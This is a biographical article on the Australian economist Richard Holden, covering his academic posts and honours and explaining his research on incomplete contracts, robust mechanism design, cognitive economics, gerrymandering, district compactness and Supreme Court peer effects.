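# Richard Holden: economist, UNSW professor and newspaper columnist

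## Education, academic posts and honours

Richard Holden (born 1974) is an Australian economist at the University of New South Wales (UNSW) in Sydney. He is Vice-Chancellor's Professor and Chief Societal Economist there, and also directs its Manos Institute for Cognitive Economics. He received his doctorate from Harvard in 2006 and taught at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and the University of Chicago before returning to Australia in 2011. Outside the university, he is best known for his regular column in the Australian Financial Review, a national business newspaper.

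Much of Holden's research is in contract theory and political economy. Contract theory is the study of how agreements and incentives work when the parties know different things or cannot write everything down. For example, when an employer cannot watch a salesman all day, a contract theorist works out how the salesman will behave under different mixes of salary and commission. Political economy, in Holden's work, means using economic models and data to study elections, political institutions and policy choices. He also writes on the economics of organisations and of law, which both draw heavily on contract theory.

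### From Sydney to Harvard, MIT and Chicago

Holden took an honours degree in economics at the University of Sydney and won the university medal in the subject. He then worked in business for about four years before he started to build theories of how companies work. He was an associate and then a senior associate consultant at the management consultancy Bain & Company in 1997 and 1998, and rose from analyst to vice president at the private equity firm Pacific Equity Partners between 1998 and 2001.

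Holden went to Harvard as a Frank Knox Scholar, an award for students from Commonwealth countries, according to the World Economic Forum's short biography, *Richard Holden*. His doctoral advisers were Oliver Hart, who later shared the 2016 Nobel prize in economics for work on contracts, and Philippe Aghion, who shared the 2025 prize for work on economic growth. Both had written about contracts that don't cover every eventuality, which became one of Holden's main subjects too.

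Holden's first academic job was at MIT's business school, the Sloan School of Management, where his old staff page gives his title as Assistant Professor of Economics. Biographies tend to list MIT both as a former employer and among his visiting posts, naming Sloan in the latter. The Sloan visit was a separate appointment, probably a good deal later. The World Economic Forum biography, which describes him as holding a fellowship that ran from 2013 to 2017, lists visiting posts only at MIT's Department of Economics and the University of Chicago Law School. The current profile, UNSW BusinessThink's *Richard Holden*, adds MIT Sloan, the Harvard economics department and Columbia Law School.

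Holden completed his Harvard doctorate in 2006, moved to Chicago in 2009 and returned to Sydney in 2011 as a full professor at UNSW, according to UNSW's *Business School Professor Elected as ASSA Fellow* (2016). His staff page at Chicago was also at the business school, now called Booth.

### UNSW and the change of title

At UNSW he has run several small research centres alongside his professorship. He was the founding director of a law and economics initiative named after the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills, and he later co-directed the New Economic Policy Initiative. By October 2024 he was also directing an education laboratory named after Bill Manos, the entrepreneur who later funded the cognitive economics institute. The laboratory's page, UNSW's *Manos Innovation Lab in Education*, reports a randomised trial of reading tests in New South Wales schools, in which the cultural setting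 of the test passages strongly affected pupils' results.

For years Holden's title was Scientia Professor, which UNSW gives to its most distinguished researchers. Many biographies, including UNSW's *Scientia Professor Richard Holden*, still use this outdated title. In November 2025 he and the accounting professor Paul Andon became interim co-deans of the UNSW Business School. *People and Places* (2026), a bulletin from the business school accreditor AACSB, records that the arrangement ended on 20 April 2026, when Andon became dean and Holden took up his present titles, including chief societal economist. UNSW's announcement (2026) describes this role as giving "senior intellectual leadership" on the economic side of the university's strategy. AACSB also lists public policy and evidence-based debate among his duties, so public argument is part of his job.

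### Honours and offices

The Australian Research Council, the federal agency that funds most university research outside medicine, made Holden a Future Fellow from 2013 to 2017. The scheme funds several years of research by mid-career researchers, who compete for it nationally. He is also a Fellow of the Econometric Society, an international body for economists who work with mathematics and statistics. Existing fellows elect new ones, and theorists tend to value the election highly.

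The Academy of the Social Sciences in Australia, a learned society whose fellows are chosen by their peers, elected Holden as one of 39 new fellows in 2016. It had already given him its early-career award twice. He was its president from the start of 2022 to the end of 2024 and is now President Emeritus. He was already writing for newspapers when he succeeded the health economist Jane Hall as president, and the Academy reported that he wanted to strengthen its public profile.

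He edits the *Journal of Law and Economics*, a University of Chicago journal that publishes research on how legal rules affect markets and behaviour. He already held the post when the World Economic Forum biography appeared. Editors choose which papers to publish, with advice from referees, and so have some influence over what the field counts as good work. His lesser affiliations include fellowships of the Royal Society of New South Wales, the Luohan Academy (a research body that the Chinese company Alibaba set up) and the e61 Institute, an economic research group in Sydney.

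In October 2024 he became chief economist of Chartered Accountants Australia and New Zealand (CA ANZ), a professional body with more than 139,000 members. CA ANZ (2024) announced that he would support its advocacy and government affairs teams with longer-term economic commentary. Its chief executive, Ainslie van Onselen, said people often ask the organisation for its views on interest rates and inflation, especially before a federal election. The appointment is evidence of his standing as a commentator more than as a researcher, and it linked him to an organisation that campaigns for particular policy reforms.

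### The Manos Institute and cognitive economics

UNSW launched the Manos Institute for Cognitive Economics in August 2025 with a $2.5 million gift from Bill Manos, the owner of Manos Capital. Holden is the director. Cognitive economics studies how limits on human reasoning and computation shape economic decisions. UNSW's *Manos Institute for Cognitive Economics* lists Robert Akerlof, an economist who also co-writes with Holden, as deputy director. It lists among the advisers Richard Thaler, the Nobel laureate in behavioural economics, the astrophysicist Brian Schmidt, and Melanie Silva, who runs Google in Australia and New Zealand.

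The institute starts from a criticism of behavioural economics, the field that Thaler and the psychologist Daniel Kahneman made famous. Behavioural economists have documented many systematic errors, such as putting too much weight on the present or staying with an existing arrangement. Knight reports in *World-first economics institute launches at UNSW Sydney* that, according to Holden, cognitive economists want to know what happens in people's minds to produce those errors. For example, a worker may never leave the pension plan that her employer picked for her. An economist could record this as a bias towards the status quo and predict that other workers will share it, or could ask where her reasoning stopped, in which case a simpler choice or a better explanation might change what she does.

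Holden gave AI as one reason for the work. He argued at the launch that people need to understand human cognition before they can judge the opportunities and dangers of "superhuman cognition". He also wants economists to work in larger teams, as physicists and chemists do, and the institute employs post-doctoral researchers and students who meet weekly. Knight, who works in the university's communications office, calls it the first institute of its kind in the world. That may be true, but Holden and his co-authors cite many economists elsewhere who are working on the same limits.

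The fullest statement of the programme so far is a theoretical paper, *Getting the Picture* (Akerlof, Holden and Li, 2024). It started from an observation by early twentieth-century Gestalt psychologists that a person can see every dot in an image and still fail to see that the dots form a smiley face. Standard economic models rule this out because they assume that anyone who knows the facts also knows everything that follows from them. Hongyi Li is the institute's research principal. The paper came out in May 2024, more than a year before the institute opened, and the authors have since rewritten it around financial decisions.

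In the July 2026 version, Akerlof, Holden and Li (2026) introduce a Mr Green, who has a capital gain of $400,000 that he can take this year or next. His other income is $100,000 this year and will be $200,000 next year. The ordinary tax is 30% of income plus 15% of the gain. A minimum tax takes 25% of income and gain combined above $100,000, and each year he owes whichever tax is larger. If he sells now, he pays $100,000 this year and $60,000 next year. If he waits, he pays $30,000 this year and $125,000 next year, which saves him $5,000 in total. He has every number he needs to work this out, but hardly anyone could see the answer without doing the calculation.

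In the model, the state of the world is a "picture" made up of "pixels", which here are the incomes, tax rates and tax bills. Mr Green starts with some facts about the picture. At each step he considers a conjecture together with a few of the facts he already has. If the conjecture follows from those facts, he adds it to his knowledge and can use it later. The crucial assumption is that he can use only a limited number of facts in any one step. The authors compare him to a computer with a vast hard drive and very little working memory.

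Mr Green needs ten facts to work out that he would owe $100,000 this year if he sold now. With a cap of ten, he gets the answer in one step. With a cap of five, he needs four steps, working out figures such as his ordinary tax and carrying each forward in place of the numbers behind it. If he has three more intermediate concepts, such as "the amount subject to the minimum tax", a cap of three is enough, though he takes seven steps. A good stock of concepts can therefore make up for a small capacity, but the work takes more steps. The authors interpret a well-known chess experiment the same way. William Chase and Herbert Simon showed players a position from a real game for five seconds. Experts could then place about 16 of 20 pieces, and novices about four. On random boards the experts did no better than the novices, as one would expect if their advantage came from familiar patterns rather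 than a larger memory.

So far Mr Green may be slow or stuck, but he is never wrong. Errors enter when people accept a conclusion that their few facts merely suggest. The authors' second character, Mr Stitch, is choosing between two suits, each with a rating from 1 to 10 for price and another for quality, where a higher number is always better. The first suit scores 10 and 3, the second 2 and 8, so the first is better on the total. Suppose he can think about only two ratings at once and looks at the prices. There are 10,000 possible sets of four ratings. The two prices cut these to 100, and in 99 of the 100 the first suit is at least as good as the second. With no information at all, that would hold in 5,335 of the 10,000. The authors turn these counts into a measure of "fit":

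fit = 1 − log(100/99) ÷ log(10,000/5,335) ≈ 0.98

A fit of 1 means that the conclusion follows with certainty, and a fit of 0 means that the facts have no bearing on it. Mr Stitch accepts a conclusion when its fit reaches his threshold. If he looks at quality instead, the conclusion that the second suit is better has a fit of 0.83. He can therefore reach only the right answer if his threshold is 0.9, but may buy either suit if it is 0.8, depending on which column he reads.

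The same arithmetic gives a reason why people struggle when there is too much to compare. If the first suit's lead on price stays the same but the number of attributes rises from two to five, the fit drops from 0.98 to 0.75, because price is now a smaller part of the comparison. Someone who cannot reach any conclusion may fall back on the default, and the authors suggest this is why defaults matter so much in retirement saving.

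This differs from a list of biases because the direction of the error depends on the problem. Mr Green will tend to sell too early if the benefit of selling is plain (he gets his money out) and the cost is apparent only to someone who puts together several facts about the minimum tax. In related work, the economists Benjamin Enke and Thomas Graeber also argue that complexity distorts choices, but in their account people drift towards a mental default that the theory takes as given. Akerlof and his co-authors derive the direction of the error from how the facts are spread out. If this holds up, it is an advantage, because someone could predict a mistake before seeing anyone make it.

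It is not yet clear whether the model holds up. The authors support it mostly with older experiments, which it explains after the fact. In one, Sheena Iyengar and Mark Lepper found that shoppers were more likely to buy jam from a display of six than from one of twenty-four. Later reviews found that this effect appears only under certain conditions, and the authors reasonably reply that their model predicts those conditions, such as many options with none that stands out. But the model is also very flexible. A person's capacity, concepts and threshold can all vary, the threshold may fall when a choice is hard, and for most of the paper nothing determines which thought comes to mind first. A stricter test would measure some of these things separately and then use them to predict the choice.

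In the last application, Holden returns to politics. Before the 2008 financial crisis, some people attributed rising house prices to sound fundamentals and others to a bubble. In the model, once certain striking conclusions take up room in a person's thinking, their first interpretation tends to persist and displace others. A politician who offers voters a simple story early can therefore gain an advantage over an opponent with an equally good story, even if both sides agree on every fact.

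## Research on contracts that cannot cover everything

An incomplete contract leaves out some future events or qualities because a court could not verify them. Two firms may both see that a component is well made but be unable to prove it to a judge. If their contract ties the price to quality, either firm can later lie about the quality.

Suppose a seller makes a component for one buyer. A basic version is worth 10 to the buyer and a good version is worth 14. The seller can make the good version by spending 3 on design beforehand, which would be worthwhile because it adds 4 in value. But they can only bargain over the price once the component exists. If they split its value evenly, the seller gets 7 for a good component and 5 for a basic one. She would be spending 3 to earn an extra 2, so she doesn't do it. This is the hold-up problem, in which one party invests too little because the other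 can renegotiate afterwards and take part of the gain.

In 1986 Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart, later Holden's doctoral adviser, argued that ownership can ease the problem. If the seller owns the tooling, she might be able to sell a good component elsewhere for 11 or a basic one for 8. When she bargains with the original buyer, she now gets that amount plus half of the extra value he offers, for a total of 12.5 for a good component and 9 for a basic one. The difference of 3.5 covers her design costs. But the buyer is in a weaker bargaining position and may invest less himself. In this theory, whether two firms should merge depends largely on whose investment matters more.

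### Making the parties reveal what they know

One objection is that a contract might make the buyer and the seller reveal the quality, since both know it. They could then set a price of 14 for good components and 10 for basic ones, and the seller would invest whoever owned the tooling. Economists call such a set of rules a mechanism. It uses reports, challenges and fines to get self-interested people to produce a chosen outcome. In *A lesson from King Solomon*, Holden traces the idea to the Bible. Two women claimed the same baby, and both knew whose it was. Solomon did not, so he threatened to cut the child in two and watched how they responded.

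Moore and Repullo (1988) designed staged mechanisms that can produce almost any outcome the parties might want, as long as the facts are common knowledge. Facts are common knowledge when everyone knows them, knows that the others know them, and so on without end. In 1999 Eric Maskin and Jean Tirole used such mechanisms to challenge Grossman and Hart's theory. If the mechanisms work, contracts need not be incomplete, and it is much less clear why ownership should matter.

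Holden and four co-authors examined how far the mechanisms depend on common knowledge. Aghion, Fudenberg and colleagues (2012), in *Subgame-Perfect Implementation Under Information Perturbations*, use an example from Hart and John Moore in which the good is again worth 14 or 10 to the buyer:

1. The buyer announces "high" or "low" quality. If he announces "high", he pays 14 and the game ends.
2. If he announces "low", the seller can let it stand, in which case he pays 10 and the game ends. She can also challenge him.
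3. If she challenges, the buyer pays a fine of 9 to a third party. He can then buy the good for 6.
4. If he buys, the seller receives the 6 and also his fine. If he refuses, she pays a fine of 9 too, and each of them has an even chance of getting the good.

The offer at a price of 6 tests how much the buyer really values the good. He gets its value minus 6 if he buys and half its value on average if he refuses, so he buys only if it is worth more than 12 to him.

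If the quality is high and the buyer announces "low", the seller will challenge. He will then buy, since 14 − 6 = 8 is better than 7, and she will collect 15 in total instead of 10. Lying leaves him with 14 − 9 − 6 = −1, compared with 14 − 14 = 0 for telling the truth. If the quality is low and he announces it honestly, she will not challenge. He would refuse to buy, because 10 − 6 = 4 is worse than 5, and she would end up with 5 − 9 = −4 instead of 10. Honesty is the buyer's best choice in both cases. It is also the only subgame-perfect equilibrium, meaning the only pattern of play in which each party does the best it can at every stage, including stages nobody expects to reach.

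### How a small doubt breaks the mechanism

In the authors' variation, neither party sees the quality directly. Each receives a private signal that is nearly always right, but the buyer's is much more accurate. For example, the seller's signal might be wrong about once in a hundred times and the buyer's once in ten thousand.

If the buyer normally reports his signal honestly and the seller relies on this, he has a reason to lie, because he can predict how she will respond. The more she trusts him, the safer the lie is. When both have seen a high signal but he announces "low", she believes him and concludes that he saw a low one. She knows that his signal is more reliable than hers, so she reasons that the good is probably worth only 10, that he would refuse the offer at 6, and that a challenge would cost her the fine. She lets the announcement stand, and he pays 10 for something worth 14.

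The argument holds for any error rates above zero, however small. Even if the parties randomise, no series of equilibria brings both of them ever closer to the intended behaviour as the errors shrink. The authors acknowledge that the outcome might still be nearly right even though the behaviour is not. If the seller in this example challenged four out of five suspicious announcements, a lie would gain the buyer 4 one time in five and lose him 1 the other four times. Lying would then average zero, the same as honesty, and he might lie only very rarely.

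A more serious problem is that small doubts can also create bad equilibria. Suppose instead that when the two signals disagree, the low one is probably right. In one equilibrium, the buyer always announces "low" and the seller never challenges. If she did challenge, he could take it as a sign that she had seen a low signal, decide that the good was poor after all, and refuse the offer. She would then lose money instead of earning 10, so she keeps quiet. Under common knowledge the buyer could not reason this way, because he would already know what she had seen. In this equilibrium the seller gets 10 whatever the quality. If better quality required spending 3 on design, she would gain nothing from it, which is even worse than the 2 she gained under simple bargaining.

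### The theorem and Hart's theory of the firm

A different series of reports and fines would not remove the problem. The general result depends on a property called Maskin monotonicity. Suppose a rule selects an outcome in one state of the world, and the state then changes without making anyone rank that outcome lower against any alternative. A Maskin monotonic rule must still select that outcome. The pricing rule in the example is not monotonic. When quality rises from low to high, the buyer likes "buy at 10" at least as much as before, and the seller cares only about money. A monotonic rule would therefore keep the price at 10, but the parties want it to rise to 14.

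The theorem assumes a finite number of states, stages and possible moves. It also assumes that, under common knowledge, every subgame-perfect equilibrium of the mechanism gives the outcome the parties want. If their rule for choosing outcomes is not Maskin monotonic, there are arbitrarily small departures from common knowledge under which the mechanism also has a bad equilibrium. In at least one state, the outcome of that equilibrium does not converge to the desired one as the departures shrink to zero. The bad equilibrium meets the demanding standard of "sequential" equilibrium, which requires players to hold consistent beliefs even after an unexpected move. An appendix extends the result to some mechanisms with infinitely many possible messages.

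The authors also kept the doubts modest by changing only the players' information, not their preferences over outcomes. Earlier work had shown that refined equilibria can fail to hold if players might have unusual preferences, such as valuing honesty for its own sake.

The theorem does not show that people will end up in the bad equilibrium, or that every kind of small doubt produces one. A Bank of England working paper, *Robustness of subgame perfect implementation* (2016), objects that people usually know their own preferences better than anyone else does, and considers only doubts consistent with this. The objection is reasonable for the bad equilibrium in the example, where the buyer lets the seller's challenge change his mind about what the good is worth to him. It is weaker against the failure of honest reporting, which arises because the buyer is better informed. A survey, *Mechanism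 Design and Active Systems Theory* (2026), still treats the theorem as the main negative result of its period and credits it with making Maskin monotonicity the central condition again.

A contract could aim for almost the right outcome, but this fails once the parties expect to renegotiate. If the contract cancels the sale with some tiny probability, the pricing rule becomes Maskin monotonic, and a mechanism can implement it. But when the contract calls for cancellation, both parties would rather trade, so they will renegotiate.

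The result defends Hart's theory against Maskin and Tirole's argument that parties who share knowledge of the facts can write contracts as if a court shared it too. That argument now looks much less secure, but it doesn't follow that contracts have to be incomplete or that ownership is the best remedy. The 2012 paper argues separately for ownership when only the buyer learns the value of the good and only the seller invests. Suppose the good is worth 14 or 10 to the buyer, and whoever holds it can sell it elsewhere for 10. A seller who owns it can ask for 13.9. The buyer pays if the good is worth 14 to him, and otherwise she sells it elsewhere for 10. Raising its value to him from 10 to 14 therefore earns her 3.9, almost the full gain of 4. Without the outside sale, an efficient contract would have to ensure that the buyer gets the good even when it is worth only 10 to him. He would then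 always claim that it was worth only 10, and the seller would have almost no reason to invest. The paper describes this as a first step, and it is only an example. But it shows that ownership can help even when the two sides know different things, a condition Grossman and Hart had not assumed.

### The mechanism in the laboratory

Holden also helped to test the mechanism on people. *The Role of Bounded Rationality and Imperfect Information in Subgame Perfect Implementation*, a 2018 paper by Aghion, Fehr and colleagues, reports sessions with 348 undergraduates at the University of Melbourne. Each container was worth either 70 or 20. The buyer announced a value, and if the seller accepted the announcement, he paid half that amount. If she challenged it, he paid a fine of 25 and could then buy the container for 25 if he had announced 20, or for 75 if he had announced 70. If he refused, the seller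 also paid 25 and nobody got the container. Unlike in the 2012 example, sellers could also challenge high announcements, although doing so never made sense.

The buyer and seller each saw a ball drawn from the container. With no noise, all 20 balls in a valuable container were red and all 20 in a cheap one were blue. In the noisy treatments, one or two of the 20 were the wrong colour, so signals were wrong 5% or 10% of the time. Everyone played ten rounds with no noise and ten with noise, in varying order and with changing partners.

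| Wrong signals | Honest buyers after a high signal | Sellers with a high signal who challenged "low" | Sellers with a low signal who challenged "low" |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.2% | 93.4% | 4.8% |
| 5% | 54.1% | 85.2% | 20.7% |
| 10% | 47.8% | 88.6% | 18.8% |

Noise clearly increased lying, as the authors expected. In extra sessions where only 1% of signals were wrong, buyers lied at about the same rate as when 5% were wrong. But three in ten buyers lied even without noise, and about a quarter were still lying in the last four rounds. The 2012 theorem cannot explain this. Confusion about the later stages cannot explain it either, because buyers almost always accepted the offer after lying and refused it after telling the truth.

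The researchers attribute the lying to buyers' fear that sellers might challenge an honest "high". An honest buyer earned 35 but would lose at least 25 if the seller wrongly challenged him. A lie earned 60, or 20 after a challenge. In follow-up sessions with 90 people, the researchers paid buyers to state their beliefs accurately. On average, buyers put the chance of a challenge at 30.4% after an honest "high" and 58.7% after a lie. The true rates were 9.1% and 85.0%. By the buyers' estimates, a lie was worth about 36.5 and the truth about 17. At the true rates, the truth was slightly better, at 29.5 against 26. Buyers who lied every time never found out how sellers would treat an honest report. Most buyers who told the truth believed they were losing money by it, so much of the honesty came from a preference for honesty and not from the mechanism.

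To test this explanation, the researchers ran sessions in which sellers could not challenge a "high" announcement. In the second half of these sessions, lying fell to 7.1% with no noise but was still 27.0% with 10% noise. Fear of unfair challenges therefore explains most of the lying when information is perfect, and noise separately increases lying.

The link between this noise effect and the theory is weaker than the table suggests. Sellers still challenged most lies, so buyers could still expect to lose money by lying. In the equilibrium the authors focus on, buyers with a high signal would never lie if everyone were selfish. The authors predict lies only by adding buyers who will give up money to punish a seller for challenging them. The experiment is good evidence that the mechanism is fragile, but not that it fails in the way the 2012 paper describes. Maskin also suggested to the authors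 that people who design their own contract would talk beforehand about how to play it, which the students could not do, and the authors agreed that this was an important point.

### Mechanisms that might work

In *Simple Mechanisms and Preferences for Honesty*, Kartik, Tercieux and Holden (2013) assume that everyone has at least a slight preference for honesty. They prove that a simple mechanism can then implement any rule, provided that there are at least two people and that a condition they call "separable punishment" holds. The players need very little strategic sophistication. Each rules out choices that are worse for them whatever the others do, then does this once more, knowing that the others have done the same.

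Holden and Wilkening, a co-author of the experiment, later designed an alternative for people without such a preference. In *Getting dynamic implementation to work*, Chen, Holden and colleagues (2023) propose a two-stage "Simultaneous Report" mechanism. The parties report at the same time, so the buyer's report cannot make the seller doubt her own signal before she reports it. According to *Legitimacy of collective decisions* (2023), the mechanism also uses payments and lotteries. It can implement any rule under complete information, and it assumes less about how people reason. Players initially expect one another to be rational, but the theory does not restrict what they conclude after a surprise.

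Chen and his co-authors prove that the mechanism withstands small amounts of incomplete information. This is consistent with the 2012 theorem, which shows only that some small doubts do damage, so a mechanism can still be safe against a narrower class of them. In the experiments, the new mechanism performed well at getting people to tell the truth, with both complete and incomplete information, and led to efficient investment in a hold-up problem where both sides had to invest. It beat several rival mechanisms on honesty and efficiency, and participants were willing to use it when they had the choice.

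Holden's 2012 paper supported Hart's theory by showing that revelation mechanisms are fragile, while the 2023 paper weakens that support by offering a sturdier mechanism. But businesses hardly ever use such contracts, and the mechanism's success in a laboratory doesn't explain why.

### Blockchain contracts and vague incentives

One possible reason is that the parties cannot commit themselves to the fines. Once both of them owe money to a third party, they would rather cancel the agreement, and courts tend to be suspicious of contractual penalties. In *Can Blockchain Solve the Hold-up Problem in Contracts?*, a 2019 working paper that became a book in 2021, Holden and the legal scholar Anup Malani argue that "smart contracts" could carry out the penalties without a court. These are programs on a blockchain, a ledger shared among many computers, that move money automatically when certain conditions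 hold. Holden and Malani concede that courts may obstruct the arrangement, but think judges may allow it when sophisticated parties have chosen to bind themselves in advance.

Even if the courts cooperate, this solves only part of the problem. A program can collect a fine, but it cannot check the quality of a component, so it still depends on what the parties report. In the Melbourne experiment, a computer enforced every fine, and many buyers still lied.

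Holden has also studied cases where it is better to leave a contract vague on purpose. Florian Ederer, Holden and Margaret Meyer (2018), in *Gaming and Strategic Opacity in Incentive Provision*, consider an employee with two tasks who knows which is easier for her, while her employer does not. For example, a branch manager responsible for sales and customer service who knows the exact bonus formula can put most of her effort into whichever task earns her money more easily. If the employer says that one task will count for more but not which, she has a reason to work at both as insurance. But she also bears more risk, and the employer may have to pay her more to accept it. Vagueness is most useful when the employer needs both tasks done well and doing one badly would waste much of the effort spent on the other.

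## Research on elections and proposals for public policy

In most American states, politicians draw the boundaries of electoral districts. The party in charge usually tries to gerrymander, which means drawing the districts so that it wins more seats than it otherwise would. The traditional method is to "pack and crack". The party packs its strongest opponents into a few districts that it expects to lose, then cracks the rest by spreading its own supporters evenly across them.

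In *Optimal Gerrymandering*, Friedman and Holden (2008) found that under fairly mild conditions cracking is never the best plan, and packing is best only sometimes. In their model, the party has only a noisy signal of each person's political position, and positions range from one extreme to the other. Voters "don't walk around with D's and R's on their foreheads", as Holden (2014) put it in a lecture. Earlier models that supported packing and cracking had assumed either that the party knows exactly how everyone will vote or that there are only two kinds of voter.

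### A state with two districts

The median voter in each district, who has half the district on either side of her, decides who wins it. If her position is μ, and B(μ) is the chance that someone at that position votes for the party on the day, the party's expected number of seats is

B(μ₁) + B(μ₂) + … + B(μₙ)

The party chooses which voters go where to make this sum as large as possible, and every district must have the same population.

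Friedman and Holden give an example in which a Republican divides a state into two districts. Voters' signals are spread evenly from −1 (most Democratic) to 1 (most Republican), and a voter's true position may be up to 0.5 away from her signal. On election day, a swing in the national mood sets a cut-off between −1 and 1, with every point equally likely, and everyone to the right of it votes Republican. The Republican therefore has a 50% chance of winning a district whose median voter is at 0, and a 75% chance if the median is at 0.5.

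| How she fills the districts | Chance in the first | Chance in the second | Expected seats |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same mix of voters in both | 50% | 50% | 1.000 |
| Right-leaning voters in one, left-leaning in the other | 75% | 25% | 1.000 |
| The most extreme quarter from each side in one, everyone else in the other | 50% | 50% | 1.000 |
| The best plan | 68.75% | 43.75% | 1.125 |

The third plan fails because strong supporters make up exactly half of the first district and some of them are more moderate than their signals suggest, so the median voter ends up at 0. In the best plan, the Republican allows for this by putting everyone with a signal above 0.375 in the first district, together with everyone below −0.625, so that strong supporters outnumber strong opponents by five to three. Those opponents would vote Democratic anywhere, and here they are too few to affect the median. If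 she moved them to the second district, they would replace moderates who might vote Republican in a good year, and her chances there would fall.

With more districts, the party matches its strongest supporters with a smaller group of its strongest opponents, then does the same with the next slice from each side. In a simulation with five districts and an evenly divided electorate, this plan wins 2.8 seats on average, compared with 2.5 without gerrymandering. The party has an 87.5% chance of winning its best district and a 13% chance of winning its worst. If it had packed its strongest opponents into that worst district, its chance there would have been 1.4%. When the signals are very poor, the advantage almost disappears, and the party wins 2.54 seats on average.

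### When the result holds

The proof that cracking is never optimal requires two conditions. A higher signal must be good evidence that a voter is further to the right, and voters' true positions must cluster around their signals. Ruling out packing also requires sufficiently precise signals, but the theorem gives no general threshold. If there are only two types of voter, pack-and-crack is optimal.

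The model leaves out geography. Friedman and Holden defend this by arguing that the legal requirement for connected districts does little to restrain anyone with a computer. For example, one Florida district ran along 90 miles of coast and was only a few hundred metres wide in places. They also assume that a party's candidates all take the same position and that the way voters are grouped doesn't affect who turns out. If an opposing incumbent is very popular, the party drawing the map may instead do best to give up her district and fill it with her strongest supporters.

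Under pack-and-crack, a party's strongest opponents still elect a few representatives of their own, but under the matching plan they are outvoted nearly everywhere. Friedman and Holden note that Black Americans were heavily concentrated at the Democratic end of the scale, so an optimal Republican map would leave them with very little representation even if the mapmakers considered only party. The courts had distinguished racial from partisan gerrymandering by intent, but the effect would be much the same.

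Real voters may be too hard to predict for the matching plan to work. Kolotilin and Wolitzky (2023) estimated a related model using precinct returns from recent US House elections. They found that uncertainty about individual voters matters more than uncertainty about the overall swing, so packing opponents is optimal and ordinary pack-and-crack comes close to the best plan. This suggests that party strategists who use pack-and-crack lose very little. The finding is consistent with the 2008 theorem, which allows packing when signals are imprecise.

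The 2008 paper also models only one party drawing one state's map. In *Optimal Gerrymandering in a competitive environment* (Friedman and Holden, 2020), two parties draw maps in different states at the same time and compete for influence in the legislature. Matching slices of voters from the two extremes is still the best plan when signals are precise, but the more states a party controls, the more extreme its most extreme districts become. Friedman and Holden explain this with the example of a party that cares only about winning a majority. If it has drawn most of the maps, it will lose its majority only when the national swing goes badly against it, so it plans for that case. It would then lose its weaker districts anyway, so it does better to move supporters into the stronger ones. The legislature therefore becomes more polarised as well as more lopsided.

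### Measuring a compact map

Courts have often treated a strangely shaped district as a sign of gerrymandering, but they have never agreed on how to measure shape. Fryer and Holden (2011), in *Measuring the Compactness of Political Districting Plans*, propose comparing each state's map with the most compact map it could have had. They take every pair of voters who share a district, square the distance between them and add up the results. Their "relative proximity index" is

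index = total for the actual map ÷ lowest total any map could achieve

A score of 1 is perfect, and higher scores mean less compact districts. Suppose six voters stand in two rows of three, with neighbours one kilometre apart. If each row is a district, the squared distances between voters in the same district add up to 24, counting each pair twice. The most compact map has two L-shaped districts and a total of 16, so the rows score 24 ÷ 16 = 1.5.

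The index treats all voters alike, and a state's size, population density and number of districts do not affect it. Fryer and Holden prove that any index that has these properties and penalises spreading a district's voters further apart will rank maps in the same order, provided distance is squared. The index also avoids a weakness that Duchin and Tenner (2024) find in nearly all the popular scores, which reduce a district to an outline on a map and ignore the units that make it up.

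Finding the lowest total is hard because there are too many possible maps to check. California, for example, had 53 districts and about 6,800 census tracts. Fryer and Holden's algorithm starts from the centres of the existing districts and draws straight boundaries around them. It adjusts the boundaries until the populations are nearly equal, finds the new centres and repeats the process.

They scored the 43 states that had more than one district, using the maps for the Congress elected in 1998 and data from the 2000 census. Tennessee had the least compact map, with a score of 2.91, followed by New Jersey at 2.27 and Texas at 1.90. Idaho had the most compact at 0.97, and Nebraska and Mississippi were both close to 1.

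A score below 1 should be impossible. The authors attribute Idaho's to their own map dividing the population more equally than the real one. But the algorithm's results also depend heavily on where it starts. When they ran it from 200 random starting points for each state, California's average score fell from 1.49 to 0.96 and Florida's from 1.39 to 0.83, because it often produced maps that were less compact than the real ones. The published rankings are therefore only approximate, although the formula is sound.

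Fryer and Holden then estimated how compact maps would have changed elections in four large states. They regrouped local voting results into the new districts and simulated each election 1,000 times, allowing for past results and incumbents. "Responsiveness" is how many percentage points the Democrats' share of seats rises when their share of the vote rises by one point.

| State | Responsiveness, actual map | Responsiveness, compact map |
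|---|---|---|
| California | 1.09 | 1.73 |
| New York | 0.48 | 2.51 |
| Pennsylvania | 1.14 | 1.56 |
| Texas | 0.89 | 1.31 |

The changes in California and New York are clearly statistically significant, while those in Pennsylvania and Texas are borderline. The maps did not significantly change bias, the advantage one party would have if the votes were split equally. Compact districts would therefore have made seats change hands more readily without making the system noticeably fairer between the parties. More responsiveness is not always better. A responsiveness of 1 means that seats move in proportion to votes, and New York would have gone from well below 1 to well above it. The simulation also assumes that people would vote the same way in their new districts.

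### How Supreme Court justices influence one another

Holden has also studied how much a single appointment can change the US Supreme Court. In *Peer effects on the United States Supreme Court*, Holden, Keane and Lilley (2021) used 110,729 votes from 8,420 cases between 1946 and 2013. A standard database classes each vote as liberal or conservative. More than a third of the cases were unanimous, but this alone is not evidence of influence, because justices who vote together may be responding to the same facts.

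The study addressed this by looking at absences. In about a quarter of cases at least one justice was missing, for example because she was ill or had already heard the case on a lower court. This made it possible to compare how the remaining justices voted when a liberal colleague was away with how they voted when a conservative one was. If a new justice votes conservative 10 percentage points more often than the one she replaces, each of the other eight becomes about 1.4 points more likely to vote conservative, which adds up to 0.11 extra conservative votes per case.

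This would be misleading if justices chose which cases to miss for ideological reasons. To check, the authors tested whether the views of absent justices also predicted the votes of those present. They found almost no relationship, with an estimate of 0.03 compared with 1.24 for the justices who took part.

They also asked whether a colleague's vote has an effect separate from her general outlook. Many justices used to sit on a federal appeals court, and they are less likely to overturn decisions from their old court, although this loyalty is weaker among those who served there longer. The loyalty gives a justice a reason for her vote that her colleagues do not share. When an ordinary colleague switches her vote from liberal to conservative, each other justice becomes about 11 percentage points more likely to vote conservative. When the colleague comes from the court whose decision is under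 review, the increase is 30 to 34 points. The second estimate is more reliable because loyalty to an old court strongly predicts how those justices vote but only weakly predicts the average vote of the whole bench.

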